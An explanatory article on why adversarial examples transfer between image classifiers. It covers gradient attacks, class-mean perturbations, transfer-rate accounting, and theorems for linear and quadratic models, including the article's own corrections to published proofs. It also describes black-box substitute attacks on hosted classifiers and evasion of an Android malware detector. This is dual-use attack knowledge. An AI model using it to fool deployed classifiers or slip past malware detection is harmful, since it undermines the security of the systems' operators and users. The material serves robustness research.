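# Why adversarial examples transfer between models: class-mean conditions and non-robust features

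## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. A person still sees the same thing in the changed image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs and reported that they often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one neural network also fools others, even some with a different number of layers or trained on different images.

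Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a company's classifier can train a substitute, craft adversarial examples against it, and send them to the company's classifier. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained the substitutes using 800 queries to each service, and the Amazon and Google classifiers mislabeled 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs, respectively.

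Transfer is also puzzling because the attacker fits the change using only the first model's internal numbers, so one might expect the second model to make mistakes on different inputs. Two explanations have shaped the discussion. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) derives conditions on the data under which adversarial examples must transfer between certain simple models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to fragile but predictive patterns that different models learn from the same data.

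### Gradients, limits and attacks

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, x is a list of 784 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and the label is one of ten digits. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss J(x, y), a number that is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇J(x, y), has one entry for each pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

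The perturbation r is the vector that the attacker adds to x, and epsilon (ε) is the maximum size allowed for r. Size is usually measured with the l-infinity norm or the l2 norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two norms. For example, moving all 784 MNIST pixels by 0.25 gives an l-infinity size of 0.25 and an l2 size of 7.

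Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Under an l∞ limit, the attack moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Under an l2 limit, the step follows the gradient, scaled to length ε. Small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in a model's output. If a linear model's score is w·x, with n weights of average magnitude m, the l∞ step shifts the score by ε·m·n. That shift grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel moves by more than ε.

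Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. It moves each pixel by a small amount α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and pulls the result back inside the limit whenever it has strayed out:

x(t+1) = Clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t), y)) ]

The repeated attack fools the model it runs on far more reliably than the single-step attack does, because it recomputes the gradient of the loss at each step.

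An attacker creates an adversarial example using one model, the source model, and then tries it on another, the target model. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label. Every transfer experiment has a target model, whether or not the attack is targeted. A targeted attack fully transfers only if the target model also returns the chosen label.

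### How to count a transfer

Tramèr and colleagues count a perturbed image only if the source and target models both classify the clean version correctly and the source model misclassifies the perturbed one. The transfer rate is the share of these perturbed images that the target model also misclassifies.

| Group of images | Number | Target model wrong on the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right on the clean image; perturbed image fools the source | 300 | 150 |
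| Both models right on the clean image; perturbed image does not fool the source | 500 | 25 |
| Only the source right on the clean image; perturbed image fools the source | 150 | 140 |
| Only the target right on the clean image; source wrong on the perturbed image too | 50 | 10 |

With all three conditions, the rate is 150 out of 300, or 50%. Counting the target model's errors on all 1,000 perturbed images gives 325, or 32.5%. That method counts 500 failed attacks as failures to transfer, and it counts errors the target model would have made anyway as successful transfers. A third rule, which keeps every perturbed image the source model gets wrong and ignores the clean images, gives 300 out of 500, or 60%.

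All of these rules are in use. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual "fooling rate" by the third. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) re-runs many published attacks under one common setting and reports the target model's plain error rate on all perturbed images. Its tables contain both distortions. The one-step attack on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scores 49.2% on ResNet-50 and 54.6% on another convolutional network, VGG-16, so it appears to work better on a model that was not used to create it. A network that had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) has an error rate of about 40% under the one-step attack, the repeated attack and several stronger ones. Because this rate hardly changes with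 the attack, it probably consists mostly of images the network mislabels even when they are unperturbed.

### One input for many models, one perturbation for many inputs

Writers on the subject often confuse transfer with universality. An adversarial example transfers when the same perturbed image also fools a different model. A universal perturbation is a single vector r that makes one model misclassify a large share of all inputs when added to them.

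A perturbation that works across models need not work across images, and the reverse is also true. An attacker can compute a separate perturbation for each photograph that fools ten models but has no effect when added to the next photograph. For the reverse case, take two linear classifiers for the same two-class task, one of which uses only the left half of each image and the other only the right half. For each classifier, a single vector can push nearly all members of a class over its boundary while leaving the other classifier's score unchanged.

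Linear models make it easy to confuse a perturbation that works across inputs with one that works across models. A linear classifier has the same weights at every input, so the best perturbation for one member of a class is the best for all of them. The same perturbation also works on a second linear classifier if its weights are similar. Goodfellow and colleagues drew both conclusions together because they thought the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point where it starts. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so the two properties need separate evidence. A model-agnostic perturbation, which the attacker computes from the data alone, can work across both images and models.

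### What experimenters have found

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would fool the source model. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained small networks on each. Changes made for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network of the same design trained on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while the error rate for noise of that size stayed below 3%. A minimal perturbation barely crosses the source model's boundary, so a second model whose boundary lies slightly further out still classifies the image correctly. Transfer rates are therefore hard to interpret without the size of the perturbation.

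In 2016, Papernot and colleagues extended the tests to other kinds of model, again on MNIST. They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. When examples were made on a logistic regression, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the most resistant, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source model, the highest being for examples made on the neural network itself. Part of this range is due to unequal attacks, because the perturbations made on decision trees were about a tenth the size of the others.

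Later that year, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly. Untargeted attacks optimised on one network fooled another in 61% to 95% of cases, with large perturbations of roughly 23 brightness steps per pixel. Targeted attacks of the same size seldom transferred from a single network, making a second network predict the chosen label in at most 4% of cases. Targeted attacks optimised on four networks together made the fifth predict the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases.

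Ten years later, kinds of attack still differ in how well they transfer, though better methods have narrowed the difference. Wang and colleagues allow each pixel to change by up to 16/255 and use ResNet-50 as the source model. A basic attack that takes many small steps fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 7.5%. A single-step attack is weaker on ResNet-50 but fools the two target models more often, at 54.6% and 11.9%. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the many small steps adapt the perturbation to peculiarities of the source model. The best untargeted method in their comparison, which averages gradients over many random alterations of the image, reaches 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on the transformer. A low transfer rate between two models may therefore reflect the attack more than the models,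 and it does not show that they share few adversarial examples.

Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen wrong label, fool most of the other models in the same benchmark less often than untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label. One method, which warps the image before each gradient calculation, fools VGG-16 on 98.7% of images when untargeted and 20.7% when targeted. For another method, which learns what image transformations to apply, the rate drops only from 95.1% to 80.5%. The targeted attacks also ran for 300 steps, compared with 10 for the untargeted ones.

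Adversarial examples can transfer even to classifiers that learn no visual features of their own. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then gave the perturbed images to classifiers that work from a hand-designed summary of edge directions, and accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. On the four classical methods, such as nearest neighbours and decision trees, the single-step attack always did more damage than PGD. The exact sizes of these drops deserve caution because the classifiers were weak, with accuracies of 23% to 41% in cross-validation, and were tested on perturbed copies of their own training images. Part of the fall may have occurred simply because the classifiers could no longer rely on memorised examples.

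A theory of transfer has to explain three observations. Adversarial examples transfer between architectures, training samples and whole families of model, so the cause cannot be an accident of one training run. They are more likely to make a second model err than to make it output the attacker's chosen label. Some pairs of models also share few adversarial examples under a given attack, so the theory cannot imply that transfer is automatic for all accurate but fragile models.

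### From local linearity to the two accounts

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation. They argued that neural networks behave almost linearly around any given input, that an adversarial perturbation works because it aligns with the model's weights, and that models trained for the same task learn similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates the last step with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s. For deep networks, the support is partial. On images that fooled a deep network, a simple linear classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time, and 84.6% of the time when it made a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every mistake that transfers. Liu and colleagues then found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are nearly perpendicular,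 although attacks transfer easily between those networks. In a space of about 150,000 dimensions, however, nearly perpendicular gradients may still be more aligned than chance would predict. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the fast-gradient direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Even where the linear explanation holds, it does not explain what in the data makes separate models vulnerable in the same direction, or when those directions would differ.

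Tramèr and colleagues give a condition on the data under which adversarial examples transfer. The class-mean direction runs from the average input of one class to the average input of the other. If every accurate classifier of a simple kind has weights that point partly along this direction, then a large enough shift against it will fool all of them, and an attacker can compute that shift without any model. The same shift can fool classifiers that first pass the input through a feature map, provided the resulting shift in the map's outputs lies mostly along the class-mean direction of those outputs.

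Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary datasets contain patterns that predict the label even on new images but can be erased or reversed by a small perturbation. In their account, standard training uses these patterns because they improve accuracy. Models trained on separate samples from the same distribution tend to learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them for the source model is likely to reverse them for the target model too.

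## The class-mean condition: when one perturbation fools many models

Tramèr and colleagues study tasks with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and classifiers that compute a score of the form

f(x) = w·φ(x) + b

The feature map φ turns the input x into a list of numbers. A linear classifier with weights w and offset b combines those numbers into a score, whose sign gives the label. φ(x) is x itself in a linear model, the products of all pairs of pixels in a quadratic model, and the output of the second-to-last layer in a neural network. The question is when a single model-agnostic perturbation will fool every accurate classifier that uses a given feature map.

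### Moving each class towards the other's average

The attacker averages the inputs in each class and takes half the difference:

δ = ½ (mean of class +1 − mean of class −1)

Let δ̂ be the same vector scaled to length 1. The attacker then adds

r = −ε · y · δ̂

The perturbation moves each input an l2 distance ε along the class-mean direction, towards the other class. The attacker has to know the true label y, because inputs from the two classes move in opposite directions.

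Call y·f(x) the signed score, which is positive whenever the classifier is right. For a linear model, the shift lowers the signed score of every input by the same amount, ε·w·δ̂. It does harm only if w·δ̂ is positive, a condition that Tramèr and colleagues write as Δ > 0, where

Δ = ŵ·δ̂

and ŵ is w scaled to length 1. They call Δ an angle, but it is the cosine of one. It equals 1 when the weights point exactly along the class-mean direction and 0 when they are at right angles to it. A Δ of 0.51 corresponds to about 59 degrees.

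They assume Δ > 0 and support this with an experiment in which every linear or quadratic model that violated the condition had low accuracy at telling MNIST 3s from 7s. This makes sense if the two classes are equally common, because the offset b then cancels and the average signed score is exactly w·δ. A classifier that is always right has a positive average, so its Δ must be positive. One that is nearly always right can have a negative Δ only if its few mistakes have very large scores.

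A classifier can be highly accurate and still have a small Δ. Suppose an input consists of two measurements. The first averages +3 in one class and −3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10. The second averages +0.3 and −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best linear classifier relies almost entirely on the second measurement and is right 99.9% of the time, but its Δ is about 0.1. An attacker who knows its weights can typically fool it with a shift of about 0.3, while a shift along the class-mean direction has to be ten times as long. In general, a shift along the class-mean direction must be 1/Δ times as long as one along the model's own weight direction to have the same effect. For linear classifiers, *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) derives transferable perturbations from the max-margin direction instead.

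### How far the inputs have to move

The size of the shift follows from an earlier result in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). For equally common classes and a linear classifier with no offset, the paper proves that the average distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most ‖δ‖ + 2MR, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, M is the largest length an input can have, and R is the classifier's error rate. So if the class means are close together, every accurate linear classifier is easy to fool.

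Tramèr and colleagues extend this to any feature map, and to an attacker who moves along the class-mean direction rather than along w. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the class means of φ(x), and measure Δ against δ_φ. Their Lemma 3 concerns a classifier with Δ > 0 and an error rate L below one half. It bounds the average length of the smallest shift along δ_φ that makes the classifier wrong:

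average shift ≤ ‖δ_φ‖ + 4 · L · max‖φ(x)‖ / Δ

The proof has three steps:

1. An input that the classifier gets right needs a shift equal to its score |f(x)| divided by w·δ̂_φ, the rate at which the shift lowers the score. An input that it already gets wrong needs no shift.
2. The average of |f(x)| is at most w·δ_φ plus a correction for misclassified inputs. The correction is at most 4 · L · ‖w‖ · max‖φ(x)‖.
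3. Dividing the second quantity by w·δ̂_φ gives the bound.

When errors are rare, the correction is small and the bound is close to ‖δ_φ‖. That length depends on the data and the feature map but not on w, so on average about the same shift is enough to fool every accurate classifier built on that map. The proof also requires the classes to be equally common, a condition missing from the lemma's statement. The general version by Fawzi and colleagues has an extra term that grows with class imbalance.

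A shift of exactly ‖δ‖ moves both class means to their midpoint. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a chosen concept from a model's internal representations, proves that when all class means coincide, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual training losses. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, which for a linear predictor is the prediction at the class mean. If the means are equal, a constant predictor that always outputs the prediction at the shared mean therefore does at least as well. The converse also holds, so every linear predictor is useless in this sense only if the class means are equal.

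The share of wrong labels is not a convex loss, though, so equal means do not force accuracy down to 50%. For example, if inputs in class +1 are 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, and class −1 is the mirror image, both means are zero, yet the sign of the input gives the right label 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can still tend to rank one class above the other when the means are equal. Lemma 3 has the same limitation because it bounds an average distance, and a few inputs far from the boundary can account for much of that average.

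On real images, ‖δ‖ is small. Fawzi and colleagues rescaled images to length 1 and found that half the distance between class means was 0.14 for MNIST 4s and 5s, and 0.06 for aeroplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10. The average distance from an image to the nearest training image of the other class was much larger, at 0.72 for the MNIST pair and 0.39 for the CIFAR-10 pair. Images of 4s and 5s were on average 0.08 from the boundary of their linear support vector machine, so its Δ is roughly 0.08/0.14, or 0.57.

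### An example with 400 coordinates

Suppose an input has 400 coordinates. Each coordinate has a mean of +0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. A single coordinate gives almost no information about the class. The vector δ has 400 entries of 0.1, so its length is 2.

For a linear model with Δ = 0.9, the signed score divided by the length of w has a mean of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is positive 96.4% of the time, which is the model's accuracy. A shift of length ε lowers the mean by ε times the cosine between the shift and the model's weights. For the class-mean direction that cosine is 0.9, so the mean falls to 0 at ε = 2 and to −1.8 at ε = 4.

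Now suppose the attacker has no access to the class means but has trained another model, also with Δ = 0.9. Each model's weights have a shared part along δ and a separate part that comes from random variation in its training sample. If the separate parts are unrelated, the cosine between the two models' weights is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Direction of the shift | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 4 |
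|---|---|---|
| Class-mean direction | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| Gradient of one independent model | 57.1% | 7.5% |
| Average gradient of four independent models | 52.0% | 4.5% |
| The target model's own gradient | 42.1% | 1.4% |

The mean shift transfers better than a real model's gradient, because an attacker who follows the gradient uses part of ε on the source model's individual part, which has no effect on the target. Averaging the gradients of several models cancels most of the individual parts and brings the direction closer to δ. This may be partly why attacks optimised on several networks transferred better in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A shift of length 4 in a random direction typically moves the score by only 0.2 standard deviations, up or down, and leaves average accuracy at about 96%.

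The example also shows how loose Lemma 3 can be. The smallest shift along δ that fools the model has an average length of 2.02, very close to ‖δ‖. Normal noise is unbounded, so the lemma does not strictly apply, but inputs typically have a length of about 20. With that length, the correction term would be 3.2 and the lemma's bound would be 5.2.

At ε = 4, each coordinate moves by 0.2, and the shifted inputs of class +1 have exactly the same distribution as the clean inputs of class −1, so no classifier, linear or not, can tell them apart. Any classifier that is right on 96.4% of clean inputs is right on only 3.6% of shifted ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use almost the same data, with one extra coordinate that matches the label with probability p. They point out that shifting the weak coordinates towards the wrong class fools separate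 classifiers trained on independent samples. With p = 0.95, they prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy falls to at most 19% against an attacker who can move each coordinate by twice its class average.

This guarantee is much stronger than Lemma 3, but it requires classes that differ only by a shift, and classes of photographs or digits differ in other ways too. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) also covers classifiers of every kind, under a different assumption about how a generator produces the data. It proves that two classifiers with nearly zero error share adversarial perturbations.

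### Carrying the shift through a feature map

For a nonlinear model, the attacker can change x but cannot add a vector to φ(x) directly. A single vector in feature space also would not work against every model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but whose features differ by an invertible linear transformation. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding the same vector to both networks' features is very unlikely to harm both, because the second network's weights are matched to the transformed features.

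Tramèr and colleagues therefore need a condition on how φ carries the input shift r into feature space. They split the resulting change in the features into two parts:

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α·δ_φ + β·q

Here q is a vector perpendicular to δ_φ and of the same length. The numbers α and β and the direction of q can vary between inputs. In units of ‖δ_φ‖, −yα measures how far the features have moved towards the other class, and β measures how far they have moved sideways. The map φ is pseudo-linear in r if the movement towards the other class is large and the sideways movement is small. In a linear model there is no sideways movement, and −yα is ε/‖δ‖.

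Their Theorem 2 has two conditions. The first is that Δ is much larger than the classifier's error rate. The second is

average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · average of |β|

If both conditions hold, then by the theorem the shifted inputs fool the classifier "with non-zero probability". The 1 comes from Lemma 3, since moving the features by ‖δ_φ‖ brings them to the boundary on average. The second term allows for the worst case, in which the sideways movement raises the signed score and the movement towards the other class must offset that increase.

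This conclusion is weak because fooling one input in a million would satisfy it, and a model with 98% accuracy is already wrong with non-zero probability on unperturbed inputs. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be easy to fool.

### An error in the proof

To limit the harm done by sideways movement, the proof bounds how strongly the weights can point along q. It uses 1 − Δ as the upper bound on the component of ŵ along q. However, for a vector of length 1, the squares of the components along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the correct bound is √(1 − Δ²), which is larger whenever Δ lies between 0 and 1. With Δ = 0.6, for instance, the sideways component can be as large as 0.8, but the proof's bound is 0.4. The factor in front of the average of |β| should therefore be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ, which is about 1.69 instead of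 0.96 at Δ = 0.51.

An example from Fawzi and colleagues disproves the theorem as published. Their images have 2 × 2 pixels and contain either a vertical line (class +1) or a horizontal line (class −1). Line pixels have the value 1 and the others 0. A small amount a is then added to every pixel in class +1 and subtracted from every pixel in class −1. The class means differ only in overall brightness, so the mean shift changes all four pixels equally. The quadratic classifier x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ classifies every image correctly by detecting the line's orientation. The formula equals (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), which stays the same when all pixels change by the same amount, so no mean shift can fool the classifier.

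The published condition nevertheless holds for this classifier when a = 0.1 and ε = 2. Its Δ is 0.87, the average of −yα is 2.42, and the average of |β| is 6.02. The right-hand side of the condition is 1.90, less than 2.42, so the theorem wrongly predicts that the shift will fool the classifier. With the corrected factor, the right-hand side is 4.41, and the condition correctly fails.

The corrected theorem has a short proof when the classes are equally common. Before the shift, the average signed score is w·δ_φ. Movement towards the other class lowers it by w·δ_φ times the average of −yα. Sideways movement raises it by at most √(1 − Δ²) · ‖w‖ · ‖δ_φ‖ times the average of |β|. Under the corrected condition, the new average is zero or less, so some inputs have reached or crossed the boundary. The proof does not require the condition on the error rate.

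### Testing the shift on 3s and 7s

Tramèr and colleagues tested the mean shift on four models trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. They used ε = 4, the l2 norm of a change of about 0.14 in every pixel. Some of the shifted images show a faint trace of another digit, but a person can still read the original. The two columns of factors below follow from their reported values of Δ.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Δ | Published factor | Corrected factor | Reported as pseudo-linear |
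|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.52 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.69 | Yes |
| Deep network (DNN) | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.08 | Yes |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.78 | No |

A perturbation made without using any model causes three of the four models to mislabel about half or more of the images. The error in the proof does not affect these measurements, because they do not depend on the theorem.

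The "Yes" entries are less secure. The paper does not report α or β for any model, so a reader cannot check these entries against the corrected condition. The correction does not affect the linear model's entry, because its β is zero. If the average |β| were 1, the corrected condition would require an average −yα of 2.69 instead of 1.96 for the quadratic model, and 2.08 instead of 1.47 for the DNN, so either "Yes" could become a "No". The CNN's "No" cannot change, because the corrected condition is stricter.

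Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the quadratic entry that every accurate quadratic classifier for this task is vulnerable to the mean shift, and that adversarial examples will therefore transfer between any accurate linear and quadratic classifiers. Without the values of α and β, the evidence supports the vulnerability claim only for the quadratic model they trained. The line images show that an accurate quadratic classifier can ignore the class-mean direction, at least on artificial data, and the XOR dataset they built from the same 3s and 7s also separates linear from quadratic models.

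Both conditions also depend on how the features are scaled. Suppose a model has two features with δ_φ = (1, 1) and weights (1, 1), so that Δ = 1. Multiplying the second feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but Δ drops to about 0.2. A "No" may therefore reflect how the features are scaled rather than the function the model computes.

The linear model's accuracy of 39% is far above the 3.6% in the 400-coordinate example, although ε is 4 in both, probably because ‖δ‖ is larger for these digits. If the linear model's scores are roughly normal within each class, a fall from 98.2% to 39% implies that ‖δ‖ is about 3.5. A shift of 4 then moves the average image only slightly past the boundary, whereas in the example the shift was twice ‖δ‖.

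The accuracies alone do not show how often the same shifted image fools two models. The linear model is wrong on 61% of shifted images and the quadratic model on 49%, so at least 10% fool both. For the linear model and the CNN, the error rates add up to only 85%, so there might be no image that fools both.

### Why the convolutional network resists

The CNN has the highest Δ of the four models and is the hardest to fool. Its weights are well aligned with its class means, so its resistance must come from how its feature map transforms the input shift.

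Later work on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of classification networks, suggests that the alignment condition is easy for networks to meet. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) shows that the last layer's weights for each class come to align with that class's mean features. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists classes of equal size and noise-free labels among the requirements for collapse. With two classes, complete collapse would mean Δ = 1. The published and corrected factors would then both be zero, so the error in the proof would no longer matter. The only remaining condition would be that the input shift moves the features far enough towards the other class.

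*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and Tsilivis, 2023) found that small adversarial perturbations computed for a particular network make its features "leap" from near one class mean to near another. Class means in feature space can also guide a transfer attack. The attack in *Headless Horseman* (2020) does without the source network's final layer and uses only the distances from an image's features to the class means. It was competitive with PGD attacks that had access to the final layer. Both results concern perturbations that an attacker finds using a trained feature map, so they do not show that the difference between average images would have the same effect.

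Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest that a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ often would not fool nonlinear classifiers of digits. On MNIST 4s and 5s, where ‖δ‖ is 0.14, they searched for the smallest perturbation in any direction that would change a classifier's label. Its average length was 0.08 for the linear classifier, 0.19 for a quadratic one, 0.24 for a cubic one, and 0.32 for the most flexible one they tried. The nonlinear classifiers therefore needed a perturbation longer than ‖δ‖ on average, even in the best direction that the search found. For aeroplanes and automobiles, where ‖δ‖ is 0.06, the averages for all the classifiers were between 0.03 and 0.06, so they give no similar reason to expect a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ to fail.

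### Ten digits and Android malware

To attack models that distinguish all ten digits, Tramèr and colleagues choose a wrong class j for each image of class i and move every pixel by ε towards class j's average:

r = −ε · sign(mean of class i − mean of class j)

With ε = 0.3, accuracy on the full MNIST dataset fell to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the CNN, with the other models in between. This limit allows much larger perturbations than the two-class test did, since changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an l2 size of 8.4. The models ranked in a similar order in both tests, with the CNN again the most resistant. The paper reports only accuracy, so it is unclear how often the models predicted the chosen class j rather than another wrong label.

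The mean shift also lowered accuracy on DREBIN, a collection of malicious and harmless Android applications, each represented as a list of yes-or-no features. The experiment used 1,000 of about 500,000 features and equal numbers of both classes, and the models had more than 94% accuracy before the shift. After the shift was added, every feature was rounded back to 0 or 1. This changed fewer than 10 features per application on average, yet accuracy dropped to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a DNN.

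The DREBIN result is informative because the data are unlike images. An average of many 3s still looks something like a 3, but the average feature list of all malware probably does not describe any working program, as Tramèr and colleagues note. The direction of the shift must matter as well as its size, because flipping 10 features at random left the models' error rate no higher than on clean data.

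## Proofs for linear separators and two-layer networks

Tramèr and colleagues assumed that the weights of every accurate linear model point partly along the class-mean direction. Later papers proved similar results, first for all linear classifiers that fit a given training set, and then for small neural networks trained with gradient descent.

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos work with directions instead of perturbations. A vector v is an adversarial direction for a classifier at an input x if the classifier labels x correctly but mislabels x + c·v for some positive number c, however large.

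### One direction for every linear separator

Take a linear classifier with score w·x + b, scaled so that w has length 1, and suppose it labels every point of a training set S correctly. Its margin γ is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. The max-margin classifier is the separator with the largest possible margin, γ*. The theory of support vector machines shows that its weights w* have the form

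w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

Only the points closest to the boundary have a non-zero αᵢ. Because Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, the two classes have the same total weight, so w* points from a weighted average of class −1 to a weighted average of class +1. The class-mean direction is built the same way, but with equal weights on all the points in a class.

Theorem 4 in the paper states that −y·w* is an adversarial direction for every separator of S at every point of S. The proof takes three steps:

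1. A separator with margin γ satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ at every training point, so yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ − yᵢb.
2. Multiplying by αᵢ and adding up gives w·w* ≥ γ·Σαᵢ − b·Σαᵢyᵢ. The last sum is zero, so w·w* ≥ γ·Σαᵢ, which is positive.
3. A shift of −c·y·w* lowers the signed score by c·(w·w*), so a large enough c makes it negative.

The inequality in step 2 is an equality for w*, so Σαᵢ = 1/γ*. The cosine between w and w* is therefore at least γ/γ*. For example, a separator with half the best possible margin has weights within 60 degrees of w*.

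The same argument works for the class-mean direction, and even for the difference between any single point of class +1 and any single point of class −1. The max-margin direction gives the best guarantee in terms of γ because it joins the closest pair of weighted averages, one from each class.

### No single step length works for every separator

By Theorem 5, the shift fools a separator at x if the step length c exceeds γ* times the signed score of x, divided by the separator's own margin γ. The score equals γ at the training point nearest the separator's boundary, so any step longer than γ* is enough there.

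Charles and colleagues then claim that one step length works for all separators of S and all points in S. Three points in the plane give a counterexample. Suppose (0, 1) and (1, 1) are in class +1 and (0, −1) is in class −1. The max-margin direction is (0, 1), and γ* is 1. The classifier with score M·x₁ + x₂ separates the points for any positive M, and its score at (1, 1) is M + 1. Moving that point down by c lowers the score by only c, so the attack needs a step longer than M + 1. M can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed step fools every separator at (1, 1). As M grows, the margin of these separators shrinks towards zero, and Theorem 5's bound grows accordingly.

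A common step length does exist for separators whose margin exceeds a fixed value, and for all separators if the attacker uses the class-mean direction instead. Suppose class +1 has n₊ training points. Every separator gives them positive scores, so their average score is at least 1/n₊ of the score of any one of them. The average score of class −1 is negative. Moving a training point of class +1 toward class −1 by n₊ times the difference between the class means therefore always takes it across the boundary. With 10,000 points per class, however, this step is 10,000 times the distance between the class means, which makes it useless as an attack.

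The main weakness of these theorems is that they don't limit the size of the perturbation. For a linear classifier, half of all directions from any correctly classified point are adversarial, because moving far enough along any of them crosses the boundary. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a random adversarial direction typically requires a step about 40 times as long as the shortest step that crosses the boundary. Two models can therefore share an adversarial direction without sharing an adversarial example within a small ε.

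### Models trained on separate samples

Theorem 7 covers two linear classifiers without offsets, each trained on its own sample of n points. It assumes that

- every input has length at most R, and both weight vectors have length at most B;
- the two samples and training runs are independent;
- each classifier gives at least a share 1 − ρ of its own training points a signed score of 1 or more.

With probability at least 1 − 4/n², there is then a set S of training points that both classifiers label correctly, and its max-margin direction is adversarial for both classifiers at every point in S. From each sample, S contains at least

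(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points. If n is 10,000, ρ is 0.05 and BR is 12, this comes to 9,000 − 2,400 − 1,214 = 5,386, or 54% of each sample. If BR is 40, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. For the linear classifier of MNIST 4s and 5s that Fawzi and colleagues measured, BR would have to be at least about 12, because the images had length 1 and lay only 0.08 from the boundary on average.

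An attacker could not compute this direction from the data alone, because S depends on which points the two trained classifiers get right. For any two linear classifiers, moving against the sum of their weight vectors, each scaled to length 1, lowers both scores unless the vectors are exact opposites. Theorem 7 therefore needs a proof only for the number of points that both classifiers label correctly. Three linear classifiers may have no direction that lowers all their scores, for example when their weight vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other.

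The paper extends the results to more than two classes. For each class k, some vector is adversarial for every accurate linear classifier at every training point of that class. The proof picks another class l and shows that the score of l eventually exceeds the score of k. A third class may still have the highest score, so the theorem guarantees an untargeted attack but not a targeted one.

### Two-layer networks with non-negative output weights

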